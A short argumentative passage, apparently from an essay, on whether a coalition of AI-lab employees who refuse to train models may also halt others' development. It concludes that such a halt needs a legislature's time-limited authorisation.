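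The last objection comes from people who never joined the coalition, such as rival developers and patients waiting for new treatments. It fails against the employees' refusal to work, because they are withholding only their own labour, but it holds against any attempt by the coalition to stop everyone else. To stop others legitimately, the coalition could ask a legislature to authorise a 90-day halt that lapses unless renewed by a vote, after hearing from opponents and a random sample of the public. Voters could then remove the legislators who decided. People in other countries could still object until their own governments had agreed. If the legislature lets the halt lapse, the employees can go on refusing to train the models, but they have no right to stop other people from taking their jobs.
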